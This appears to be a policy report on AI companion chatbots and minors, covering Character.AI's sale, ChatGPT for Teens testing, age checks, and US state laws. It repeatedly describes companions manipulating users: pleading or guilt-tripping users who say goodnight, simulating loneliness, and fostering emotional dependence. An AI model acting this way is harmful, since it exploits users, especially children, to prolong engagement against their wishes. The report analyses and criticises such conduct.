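The sale of the company shows how fragile a voluntary safeguard can be. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general are trying to block the sale over children's privacy. They say the data include chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. If that figure is right, the company still held many children's conversations a year after it stopped them. This doesn't mean the ban failed, because the minors' accounts may be dormant or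 used only for Stories.

On December 2 Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, as the winning bidder for its consumer platform. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at more than $32 million and says that no accounts or data of under-18 users will go to the buyer. The accounts of children whom the age check mistook for adults would presumably still transfer. The buyer promises to maintain Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards", but the announcement doesn't mention the ban on open-ended chat or any other specific safeguard. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the contract the bidder signed in November, promises about users' privacy end when the sale closes. The bankruptcy court has set a hearing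 for December 7 and 8. The new owner can decide which safeguards to keep, unless the judge adds conditions or a state law already requires them.

### What OpenAI offers teenagers instead

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, as part of ChatGPT rather than as a separate app or model. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* from the Youth AI Safety Institute, a unit of Common Sense Media, describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, filters and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that seem to belong to people aged 13 to 17.

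| Safeguard | Character.AI | ChatGPT for Teens |
|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | Estimate from chats and linked accounts; selfie or ID to prove adulthood | Estimate from stated age and account behaviour |
| Minors' access | No open-ended chat; stories, videos and streams remain | Open-ended chat with extra restrictions |
| Break reminders | Notification after an hour | Reminders that "may encourage breaks" |
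| Romantic role-play | Closed to recognised minors along with open-ended chat | Written rule against romantic language and first-person sexual role-play |
| Goodbyes | Manipulative replies to 26.5% of farewells in the Harvard audit | No listed feature; a general rule against encouraging emotional dependence |
| Parental tools | Reports on activity and time spent | Quiet Hours, some settings, alerts in "limited high-risk situations" |
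| Crisis referral | Pop-up link to a suicide prevention line | Referrals in the chat |
| Testing | Promised an independent non-profit safety lab | Internal tests, including one for emotional reliance |

(Apart from the Harvard figure, the entries are what the companies have announced, and some of the features work poorly.)

The Institute had tested ChatGPT with simulated teenagers in July and early August. After the launch, it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 prompts in all. Testing before and after the launch shows what the new settings changed better than a single test would, though OpenAI could also have altered the model in between. The Institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of products it reviews, and says it keeps full editorial control.

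It rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The product's refusals of explicit sexual role-play held up, but other protections failed, and some did worse than before the launch. Child-safety experts were wary from the start. Those interviewed for *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) said the company must first prove it can be trusted.

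### Guessing a user's age

Every protection for minors depends on the operator recognising a minor. Age prediction estimates a user's age from behaviour instead of requiring proof. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the method for consumer accounts in January. The model uses the account's age, when and how the person uses the product, what they talk about and the age they gave. For example, homework questions every weekday afternoon might lower the estimate. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI automatically places users in the teen version if the system judges them to be under 18 or they state an age between 13 and 17.

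Character.AI's system is similar but has a second stage. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reported that the company at first judged age by the type of character a user chose. Its in-house tool also analyses chats and connected accounts, according to Futurism. The system immediately moves anyone it classifies as a minor to the restricted version. To get back, an adult must verify their age through Persona, an outside company, which may require a selfie or a government ID (PiunikaWeb, 2025).

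If the software mistakes an adult for a child, the adult is annoyed and may have to hand over a document. The reverse mistake is much more serious, because the child gets the adult product with none of the protections in the table.

The Institute found the second mistake repeatedly. Its testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days, and none switched to the teen version, even after a tester said she was 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The model relies on usage history, which new test accounts lack, so it may do better with a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months. Ignoring a stated age is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's launch post names stated age as a trigger, unless the company meant only the age entered at registration.

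Safeguards may also vary by country. Local News Matters reported that Character.AI introduced its age checks in the United States first and promised to extend them globally "in the near future". Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, tells families that users enter only a birth date, which they can easily fake, so either the checks haven't reached Wales or the guide is out of date.

People draw opposite conclusions from weaknesses like these. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, argues that the checks should be compulsory. ITIF counts age verification among the "ineffective social media approaches" that legislators are copying into chatbot bills. The failed test accounts support ITIF's doubts about age prediction, but they aren't evidence against ID checks, because the Institute's testers never had to pass one.

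### Classifiers that watch for danger

Several safeguards rely on classifiers, which are programs that estimate how likely a conversation is to belong to a category such as self-harm. The operator chooses the score at which, for instance, the chatbot offers a crisis line or the app alerts a parent. Setting that score low gives parents false alarms and may lead teenagers to stop confiding in anyone, but if it is high, the system misses children in danger.

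ChatGPT seems to err towards not alerting parents. The Institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversation on sensitive topics, so the Institute suspects that they depend on accumulated history rather than the seriousness of a message. A parent who has linked an account would expect to hear about an explicit mention of suicide, even if waiting for a pattern is a deliberate way to avoid false alarms.

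Crisis referrals did somewhat better, but after the launch ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals the Institute thought were needed. It fell below the Institute's 95% threshold on three of the five most severe harms.

These classifiers detect signs that the user is in danger, so even a perfect version would miss the goodnight plea. Catching manipulation requires a classifier that checks whether the chatbot's messages press the user to stay. The filter that Liao and colleagues trained on companions' failures showed that the technology for this is still poor.

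### Written rules and the October 2026 Model Spec

Companies can also try to prevent bad replies by training the model on written rules of behaviour. In one common method, the model drafts replies, a second model grades them against the rules, and further training makes replies like the highly graded ones more likely. The trained model tends to follow the rules but can break them in an unfamiliar conversation. Anthropic writes that *Claude's Constitution* plays "a crucial role" in training, but that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect" the document's ideals.

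OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on October 29, 2026, reorganises it around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". The update adds default behaviours that support human agency and a subsection on how past conversations and stored memories should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants.

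The value clearly counts against pleading with a user who has said goodnight. A chatbot could use its memory of her early start tomorrow to encourage her to sleep, or it could keep her talking by bringing up the quarrel with her sister that she finds hardest to leave alone. Guidance that ties memory to the user's own intentions favours encouraging her to sleep.

The value helps much less with the teasing line from the Harvard experiments, "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The user is free to leave, and she may be glad of the remark. A general complaint in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) applies here. He argues that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach the model, or the reader, what to do in difficult cases. He finds the new Spec similar to the old one in practice. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed style guidance, which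 leaves more to the model's judgement and gives an outside auditor fewer specific instructions to check.

OpenAI has been more concrete about reliance elsewhere. According to Search Engine Journal, in October 2025 it defined emotional reliance as signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. It began testing whether its models avoid replies that reinforce such attachment, and said future models would have to meet the same expectation. The company reported that an updated GPT-5 produced 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards, but a relative figure doesn't show how many such replies remain. For example, a fall from 10% to 3% is a 70% reduction, but with a billion weekly users, 3% of conversations would still be a very large number.

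The rules for teenagers come closest to a direct ban on manipulative engagement. In its August announcement, quoted by the Youth AI Safety Institute, OpenAI rules out romantic talk, any encouragement of emotional dependence and any hint that ChatGPT has feelings or is conscious. The goodnight plea would break this rule twice, because the companion claims to be lonely and makes the girl responsible for relieving its loneliness. But the rule applies only to ChatGPT's teen accounts, and only if the age check has worked.

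The Institute found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it like a person. OpenAI had promised to reduce this, so it failed by its own standard. The finding is weaker evidence of manipulation, because friendly talk can simply be warmth. Testing how ChatGPT responds when users say goodbye would measure manipulation more directly.

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations to find out how often the chatbot undermined people's own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. It concluded that the potential for this appeared to be rising. This problem is related to manipulative engagement but distinct from it, because a companion can keep someone up late without changing their beliefs.

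### What could pass for custom

Break reminders could reasonably be called an industry custom, at least for minors, but that matters little because California's SB 243 already requires them for known minors. A company with Californian customers has to provide them whatever its rivals do. They are also weak protection against manipulation, since an app can display a break reminder in the same window as a companion message begging the user not to leave.

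Character.AI and OpenAI also both estimate users' ages, but they use the result very differently. Character.AI bars suspected minors from open-ended chat, while OpenAI lets them keep chatting under different rules. An operator could cite both companies to support checking age, but not to show that the industry agrees on what a 15-year-old should then be allowed to do. Parental tools also vary, from activity reports to alerts about danger.

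Limits on romantic role-play with minors seem to be the most substantial safeguard that companies share, and the Institute's test suggests that ChatGPT's refusals of explicit romantic role-play work. These limits remove one setting in which a companion might act jealous or heartbroken, but a character that plays a best friend can still make a teenager feel guilty for leaving.

Companies have no common practice for responding when users say goodbye. In the Harvard audit, two apps replied manipulatively to most goodbyes and one never did. The underlying models that Huang and colleagues tested also varied widely in how well they followed a code that forbids engagement hooks.

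ITIF wants policymakers to promote industry standards and meaningful parental controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for duties written into law over voluntary commitments. On manipulative engagement, the record of 2026 favours legal duties, because the strongest voluntary measure, Character.AI's ban, may now depend on a buyer that hasn't publicly promised to keep it. The two positions are closer than they sound on parental controls, because ITIF asks for meaningful ones, and an alert that doesn't go off when a child mentions suicide isn't meaningful, however many companies offer it.

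## What do US state laws require of operators?

Companies share no practice on goodbyes, so an operator's duties depend mostly on the statutes. On September 1, 2026, Tobey and colleagues counted companion laws in twelve states: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. California's governor then signed SB 1119 on September 10, and New York's signed S9051B on October 28, bringing the total to fourteen laws in the same twelve states.

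Most of these laws haven't taken effect yet. As of early December 2026, operators have to comply with Hawaii's law and the first laws of California and New York. Of these, only Hawaii's has a rule on manipulative engagement. The Washington, Oregon and Connecticut laws and New York's S9051B take effect on January 1, 2027, and most of SB 1119 takes effect on July 1.

State legislators have written the rule in three main ways. New York's S9051B makes it "unlawful" to provide certain listed features to minors. Washington requires operators to "implement reasonable measures" against a list of techniques, so a bad message doesn't by itself break the law if the operator took reasonable precautions. Bills in California and Connecticut would have kept a companion away from minors if it was reasonably foreseeable that it "is capable of" certain behaviour, but neither state enacted that test.

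Suppose an operator tests its companion on 3,000 simulated goodbyes from teenagers without a failure, but the companion later begs a real 15-year-old to stay. Under a duty to take reasonable measures, the operator has a strong defence. Under a ban, the message itself may be a violation. Under a capability test, the operator was probably in breach before the teenager logged on, because a language model that can write a friendly goodbye is also capable of pressuring the user to stay.

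### Reasonable measures in Washington and Oregon

Washington's HB 2225 began with a ban. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), an early version, told operators to "prohibit the use of manipulative engagement techniques" with minors and named four of them:

- prompting the user to return for emotional support
- excessive praise meant to build attachment
- imitating a romance
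- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), as amended by the House, requires only "reasonable measures to prohibit" such techniques, but it doubles the list to eight. The additions are isolating the user from family and friends, encouraging secrecy from parents, discouraging breaks, and presenting a purchase as necessary to maintain the relationship.

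The amendments also changed which chatbots the bill covers. The early version used the same three-behaviour definition as New York's 2025 law, while the engrossed version covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship. The engrossed version also drops a definition under which an operator "knows" a user's age if the user states it in the chat. Overall, the amendments softened operators' duty and narrowed what counts as knowing a user's age, but they lengthened the list and applied it to more products.

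Washington's governor signed the bill on March 24, 2026. The signed law kept the duty to take reasonable measures, according to Mondaq's *Washington State Enacts First of Its Kind Chatbot Disclosure Law*. IAPP's *A View from DC* quotes the law's clauses on romantic bonds and purchases. The law's exclusions differ from those in the engrossed version. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists narrowly tailored educational tools among the signed law's exclusions.

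Oregon passed its law in the same month, and Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives both laws the same starting date. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a shorter list than Washington's law but includes rewards, which Washington's omits. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from giving minors a system of rewards or affirmations "either on a variable schedule or otherwise". The words "or otherwise" extend the rule from unpredictable rewards to predictable ones, such as a badge for every seventh daily login. "Affirmations" could extend it to praise.

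Oregon's rule on rewards applies only if their purpose is to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time a user spends with the companion. If an operator said that its badges celebrate progress, the best evidence to the contrary would be a plan or email that describes them as a way to lengthen sessions.

When a user wants to end a conversation, cut down her use or delete her account, Oregon prohibits the companion from responding with "unsolicited messages of simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment", or otherwise trying to arouse guilt or sympathy. The prohibited conduct closely matches what De Freitas and colleagues call emotional neglect. The clause probably doesn't cover a teaser such as "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which works through curiosity rather than guilt. Washington's clause on discouraging breaks might cover it, but an operator could reply that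 a teaser isn't an argument against taking a break.

An operator could also argue that the plea wasn't "unsolicited" if a teenager had asked for a jealous, clingy character. Oregon also requires reasonable measures against statements that "simulate emotional dependence on the user", which describes the plea whether or not she asked for it. But the law lists these as examples of statements that would make a reasonable person think the companion is human, so an operator could argue that the requirement doesn't apply to an obviously artificial character.

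Oregon kept the three-behaviour definition that Washington dropped. One of the three behaviours is asking unprompted emotional questions, so an operator could try to avoid the whole law by preventing its companion from asking any. Removing those questions might benefit some users, but the companion could still plead with users to stay when they say goodnight.

### Outright bans in Hawaii and New York

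The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3001, took effect on July 14, the day the governor signed it. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must not provide "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" with the intent to encourage more engagement. It must also "not allow" the companion to produce outputs that discourage the user from disengaging. Neither clause exempts an operator that took sensible precautions.

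The disengagement clause is the shortest of the state rules on users leaving a conversation, and one of the broadest. It covers lonely pleas and teasing remarks, whether or not the output is manipulative. Its literal wording forbids even honest persuasion, such as a language-practice bot reminding a user who wants to leave about Friday's test.

For sexual content, the same subsection requires only reasonable measures. An operator in Hawaii could therefore defend itself if an explicit image got past good safeguards, but not if a needy goodbye did. Legislators probably borrowed the sexual-content clause rather than judging the goodbye to be worse, since the clause follows California's SB 243 almost word for word.

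New York's ban is much longer. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) has twelve entries in its list of unsafe features:

- **Seeming to be a person:** suggesting that the companion is human, alive or has human emotions; implying a personal or professional relationship with the user; offering personal opinions or emotional appeals; and deceiving minors about its being a machine.
- **Drawing the user in:** flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions about the user's emotions; using personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago; and putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails.
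- **Dangerous content:** promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation; and sexually explicit material.
- **Later additions:** any other feature that the attorney general identifies by regulation as simulating companionship or deceiving minors.

The list bans a good deal that isn't manipulative, including personal opinions such as a chatbot telling a 16-year-old "I think you'd enjoy chemistry," whether or not the remark keeps her talking. Yet it doesn't mention variable rewards. New York's law is better described as a ban on simulated friendship with minors than as a rule on manipulative engagement. Brinsa, citing the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that unprompted emotional questions were part of New York's definition of a companion in 2025, and that a year later the state listed them as unsafe for minors.

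The memory rule could do harm. In another of the Forum's examples, a child tells a chatbot she has a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The law may bar the chatbot from using her earlier message to warn her. California's SB 1119 also restricts memory for children, but it exempts information necessary to keep the child safe.

Operators may decide that the simplest way to comply with a ban is to exclude minors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Business Council of New York State said an earlier draft would "effectively ban minors" from useful tools. The prediction is plausible for a general assistant, whose operator can't promise that it will never flatter anyone. An operator that has tested carefully might argue that one stray sentence isn't a "design feature", the law's term for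 what it bans, but that argument is risky given the law's "at any point" wording.

### From "capable of" to "industry standards" in Connecticut

Connecticut's SB 5 does not contain a capability test, although several published accounts say it does. An earlier version of the bill had one. DLA Piper (2026), the firm where Tobey and colleagues work, wrote in May that the state had adopted the test. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), dated April 22, still described the test after a Senate amendment, so either the change came late or the summary was out of date.

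The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), as enacted, bars an operator from providing a companion to a user it knows or has reason to believe is under 18 unless it has instituted measures "that meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent listed behaviour. The law firm blog Inside Global Tech describes the requirement in the same way. Industry standards are therefore the legal test in Connecticut, whereas operators elsewhere can cite them as evidence that their measures were reasonable.

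Connecticut's list of manipulative techniques has eight entries, including simulated loneliness when a user wants to leave, and closely follows Washington's. But Connecticut covers only a technique "that is intended to extend interaction", whereas Washington's engrossed bill refers to techniques that "cause" the companion to prolong an emotional relationship. If a model learned to plead because pleading kept users talking, an operator in Connecticut could say that nobody intended it. The state might answer that the operator intended longer sessions and tuned the model to produce them.

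The act doesn't define "industry standards". If the phrase means customary practice, it gives little guidance on how a companion should handle goodbyes, because companies have no common practice there. An operator would argue that it can't fall short of a standard that doesn't exist. The state could respond that the act forbids the product unless the operator meets the condition, and that an operator with no standard to cite hasn't met it.

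The state's reading would keep AI companions from minors in Connecticut until someone wrote a standard. The legislature seems unlikely to have intended that, because it had just dropped the capability test, which would have had much the same effect. The operator's reading, by contrast, would require almost nothing where safeguards are weakest. A court would probably look for something in between, such as the practice of the more careful companies or a published voluntary standard.

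The Senate amendment also removed a safe harbour program and added a pilot program under which the state could approve up to five independent organisations to verify compliance with its AI and privacy laws. If these organisations publish their criteria, operators and the state will have a more definite basis for resolving disputes about compliance.

### How California dropped one clause and then wrote fourteen

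California nearly regulated variable rewards in 2025. Spring drafts of SB 243 would have required operators to take "reasonable steps" to stop companions from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". This clause protected users of every age. The drafts would also have required regular outside audits.

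A version of the engagement clause was still in the California bill when an Assembly committee analysed it. The final text, which the governor signed on October 13, 2025, contained neither the clause nor the audits. The bill texts don't explain why. The clause may have been removed because it was too broad, since a companion that told an adult about a new feature would have been encouraging usage. The resulting law contains little about engagement, and Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warned companies that complying with it would not be enough in Washington and Oregon.

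The same year, the governor vetoed AB 1064, an AI companion bill with a capability test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) presents the new bill as part of the effort to build on SB 243 after that veto. The bill, which legislators named Adam's Law, would impose a duty of reasonable measures tied to fourteen specific kinds of behaviour toward children.

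The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lists discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, and encouraging reliance on the companion for emotional support. It also lists claiming to be capable of emotion or to understand the child through a special relationship. The lonely goodnight plea would fall under at least one of these, since loneliness is an emotion. The list doesn't mention rewards, so it doesn't restore the rewards clause that was removed from SB 243 in 2025.

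California legislators rewrote their rule on flattery during the summer. A June version targeted "excessively sycophantic" responses, defined by their effect on engagement and the user's autonomy. The final text refers to praise that is "disproportionate to the context", which a reader can judge from the transcript without knowing why the model produced it. The Future of Privacy Forum was worried about the example "I'm proud of you for telling me that". California's wording handles this example better than New York's because the praise is proportionate if a child has just disclosed bullying.

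SB 1119 also sets fixed limits that don't depend on a judgment of what is reasonable. By default, a child's companion keeps no memory of past conversations and sends no push notifications, and use is limited to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. A regulator could easily check them, but they restrict time rather than manipulation, so a companion could still plead with a child during a permitted session.

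An operator that allows child users must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion. It must cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and if it relied only on public benchmarks, justify that choice. These records would help a court decide whether the operator's precautions were reasonable. However, the assessment covers only certain harms, including severe psychological harm, so an operator could complete it without measuring a companion's pleas to keep chatting if they only keep children up late.

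Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most companies that make only companions, whose products are the most likely to rely on emotional attachment.

Read literally, SB 1119 leaves a six-month gap between SB 243's duties toward known minors, such as break reminders, and the duties that replace them. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the date SB 1119 takes effect. Nothing in the text postpones the deletion of the old duties beyond that date, but the new ones don't start until July 1. Few operators are likely to remove their safeguards in the meantime, but SB 243 would no longer require those safeguards.

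| Law and starting date | Duty on engagement with minors | "I'll be so lonely without you" | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | Unpredictable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii SB 3001, July 14, 2026 | Outright ban | Covered | Covered | Banned if meant to increase engagement |
| Washington HB 2225, January 1, 2027 | Reasonable measures | Covered | Arguable | Not mentioned |
| Oregon SB 1546, January 1, 2027 | Reasonable measures | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered, as are predictable rewards |
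| Connecticut SB 5, January 1, 2027 | Measures that meet or exceed industry standards | Covered | Arguable | Not mentioned |
| New York S9051B, January 1, 2027 | Outright ban | Covered | Unclear | Not mentioned |
| California SB 1119, July 1, 2027 | Reasonable measures | Covered | Arguable | Not mentioned |

(The entries on the two messages are interpretations of the wording, not court rulings. The Washington entries follow the engrossed bill.)

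### What adults get

The rules on manipulative engagement in these six states are meant to protect minors. For adults, the laws mostly require disclosure and help in a crisis. New York's 2025 law, for example, requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to a crisis centre and remind them every three hours that they aren't talking to a human (WSHU, 2025). Connecticut also requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age.

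The experiments on manipulative goodbyes used adults, but the new rules leave adults out. Legislators can reasonably argue that an adult is entitled to choose a possessive companion and that a child needs more protection. That argument is weaker for an adult who never asked for a possessive character and has just said she wants to go to bed.

New York's restrictions for minors will indirectly benefit some adults. An operator may offer the restricted features only if it has checked the user's age by an approved method and doesn't know her to be a minor. An adult whose age hasn't been checked therefore gets the children's version. A user's own statement of her age is enough only if she says she is a minor.

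In California, operators must determine every user's age or give everyone the children's protections. For apps, Eichen and Leong expect most operators to rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system, which asks for the user's age at account setup. An operator that excludes minors only has to check ages and publish how it does so. That could make other companies want to end open-ended chat for minors, as Character.AI decided to do.

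The other four states start with what an operator knows about a user's age. Washington's engrossed bill applies if the operator knows the user is a minor or directs the product at minors. Hawaii requires knowledge or "reasonable certainty", and its legislature said it wanted to avoid forcing companies to collect identity documents. Oregon and Connecticut also cover operators that have "reason to believe" a user is a minor. The tester who stayed in the adult version of ChatGPT after saying she was 13 had surely given the operator reason to believe she was a minor.

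Connecticut gives operators a defence if they had reason to believe, before providing the companion, that the user was an adult. If a girl signs up with an adult's birth date, the defence seems to protect the operator at the start. It's less clear that the operator can go on relying on that date after she mentions her eighth-grade homework, which gives it reason to believe she is a minor.

A strict rule therefore doesn't always protect more children than a lenient one. Hawaii's ban allows no excuses, but it applies only to users the operator has recognised as minors. California's law makes it much harder for an operator to overlook a child, even though it requires only reasonable measures.

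### Where the laws rely on clinicians

Several of the laws refer operators to outside expertise, almost always on suicide and self-harm. SB 243 and Hawaii's law require "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, and Oregon and Connecticut require them for detecting it. Oregon and Connecticut also use the phrase "clinical best practices and expertise" for how a companion should respond when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after an initial referral. These duties protect users of all ages. (Tobey and colleagues found references to clinical practice only in Oregon's and Hawaii's laws, but the enacted texts in California and Connecticut have them too.)

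The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that Connecticut doesn't define either phrase, so operators may wonder which detection tools or how much clinical advice would be enough. But an operator can at least ask a psychiatrist how to assess suicide risk and compare the answer with existing research.

Some narrower rules about minors also rely on clinical standards. SB 1119 defines disordered eating by "widely adopted clinical standards or guidelines". It also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from diagnosing or treating a child unless the companion is a regulated medical device. Connecticut lets a companion offer minors mental health services if, among other conditions, it is designed for that purpose and its developers use clinical best practices.

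None of these clauses applies to rewards or goodbyes. Clinicians have no comparable body of practice on how software should let a teenager leave a conversation. The Forum points out that Connecticut's law also leaves "inappropriate emotional dependence" undefined.

The two phrases in Connecticut's act could lead to different results. An "evidence-based" method needs evidence that it works, while a method may meet "industry standards" just because other companies use it. If every operator installed the same untested filter for needy goodbyes, the filter might satisfy the rule on manipulation, but an equally untested filter for suicidal messages would fail the "evidence-based" requirement. To get the stricter result for manipulation, an attorney general would have to argue that a measure cannot meet any standard "to prevent" manipulation without some evidence that it works.

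## How has Colorado tried to define "reasonable measures"?

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, HB 26-1263, requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against simulated emotional dependence but does not define the phrase. In August 2026 Attorney General Phil Weiser's office, the Colorado Department of Law, proposed rules that list what it will consider when it judges those measures. The rules are meant to settle in advance the kind of dispute that Connecticut left for later.

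Governor Polis signed the Act on May 29, 2026, and it applies to operators from January 1, 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* summarises their duties. Operators must estimate users' ages, disclose that the chatbot is AI, write protocols for handling suicide and self-harm, and report to the attorney general every year. They must also give minors and parents tools to manage accounts and privacy.

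The Act applies a different test to each of its main protections for minors. It restricts giving points as rewards at unpredictable intervals "with the intent to encourage increased engagement". Operators must take "technically feasible measures" on sexual content, and reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from producing a response that "simulates emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports".

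### Rules that the Act did not require

Colorado passed another AI law in May, covering automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It requires the attorney general to write rules before January 1, 2027. The Chatbot Safety Act has no such requirement, but the attorney general's office added chatbots to the same rulemaking.

The Colorado Attorney General's office explains on its web page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, that rules would clarify operators' obligations, especially what the annual report must contain. The Act lets the attorney general demand "any additional metrics" needed to tell whether safeguards work, but doesn't specify any. The legislature placed the Act inside the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, so the office relies partly on its general power to make whatever rules are necessary to administer that law.

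The August 11 draft contains both requirements and lists of factors. Under Rule 9.2, an age-check method "must" meet nine conditions. Rules 11.3 and 11.4 list factors that the department "will consider". An operator that never tests its companion therefore doesn't break Rule 11.4, but if investigated, it would lack the evidence that the department plans to ask for.

The law firm Seyfarth warned in August that the draft could require "significantly more compliance infrastructure" than the statutes alone suggest. That seems right for emotional dependence, since the phrase "reasonable measures" does not explicitly require a company to rerun its tests after every model update.

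### Badges, streaks and spinning wheels

Rule 11.2 deals with rewards. The Colorado Department of Law would include leaderboards, badges, login streaks, trivia games, prize wheels, and extra features that users unlock by staying longer or coming back more often.

Liability under the Act depends on the operator's intent, which is hard to prove. Under the draft, the department may consider whether a reward makes a minor's sessions longer or more frequent "through variable reinforcement", so it may treat the reward's effect as evidence of the operator's intent. An operator that tested a badge on some users, saw their sessions lengthen and then gave it to everyone would struggle to argue that it had another purpose.

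Rule 11.2 establishes that a login streak is a reward, but the Act restricts only rewards given at unpredictable intervals. An ordinary streak is probably still legal, because the user knows that the badge comes on the seventh day. Oregon avoided this gap by adding "or otherwise" to its clause.

It's also unclear whether the rule covers affection, the reward that companions are best placed to give. A companion that is distant most evenings and suddenly affectionate on others could keep a teenager checking her phone without awarding points. The department could argue that affection is a "similar reward" because its list is open-ended, but every example on the list is a game mechanic or an extra feature.

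### Industry practice as proof that a safeguard is possible

For sexual content, Rule 11.3 lists seven factors, and the first is whether comparable safeguards are "already used elsewhere in the industry". This factor concerns whether a safeguard is feasible, not whether most companies use it, so one company's use is enough. If a single competitor reliably blocks explicit role-play with minors, then blocking it is feasible, even if nine others don't.

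An operator gains much less from showing that nobody uses a safeguard, because the department would still ask what available technology could do. Asserting that something is impossible wouldn't be enough either, because the department would look for records showing that the operator evaluated and tested a measure, documented its failures, considered alternatives and found that additional safeguards weren't technically feasible.

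### Six behaviours to test for

Rule 11.4, on emotional dependence, weighs an operator's testing, its checks after updates, its monitoring (including of users' reports) and its repairs. It names six behaviours that the tests should include:

- suggesting that the user is talking to a human
- claiming to be in a "minor-adult romantic relationship"
- encouraging a minor to withdraw from parents or other trusted adults, or to put the chatbot ahead of real-world support
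- encouraging a minor to keep the conversations secret
- presenting itself as the child's main, exclusive or preferred relationship, or as uniquely able to understand or care for her
- using loneliness, abandonment, guilt or distress to keep her engaged

The last item describes the goodnight plea, but none of the six clearly covers the teasing "one more thing". The romance item is also oddly narrow. A companion that plays a 15-year-old boyfriend isn't claiming a minor-adult relationship, so an operator could test for exactly what the draft names and still miss one of the most likely ways for a teenager to get attached. The item on exclusive relationships might cover this companion if it acts jealous.

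Suppose an operator simulates 3,000 conversations in January in which a teenager says goodbye, and finds that the companion never pleads with them to stay. In March it releases a new model and doesn't repeat the test. In April parents start sending screenshots of the companion begging their children to stay, and in June the operator fixes the problem.

The January test counts in the operator's favour, but the March update counts against the operator, because the department will ask whether the safeguards still worked afterwards and the operator doesn't know. The screenshots help the operator only if somebody read them in April. The draft doesn't specify how many weeks "promptly" allows for the repair.

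The draft also sets no acceptable failure rate for a companion's replies, though it is quite exact about things that are easy to measure. For example, the notice telling a minor that she is talking to AI must stay on the screen throughout the conversation, in type at least as large as the largest other text. For replies, the department offers only a method of inquiry, so an operator can show that it tested but can't know whether its results are good enough. Operators could also use that uncertainty to support a constitutional complaint about vagueness.

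Good testing can also help an operator argue that its service is exempt, before anyone asks whether its measures were reasonable. Two of the Act's exemptions depend partly on whether a service is "designed to encourage emotionally dependent interaction". Under Rule 8.2, the department would look for features that raise emotional intensity from one session to the next, or "reinforcement loops" that bring users back for reassurance. It would also look at whether the operator tests its safeguards, whether they survive updates and whether it repairs weaknesses. Considering these practices rewards testing, but it is a strange way to decide what a product was designed for.

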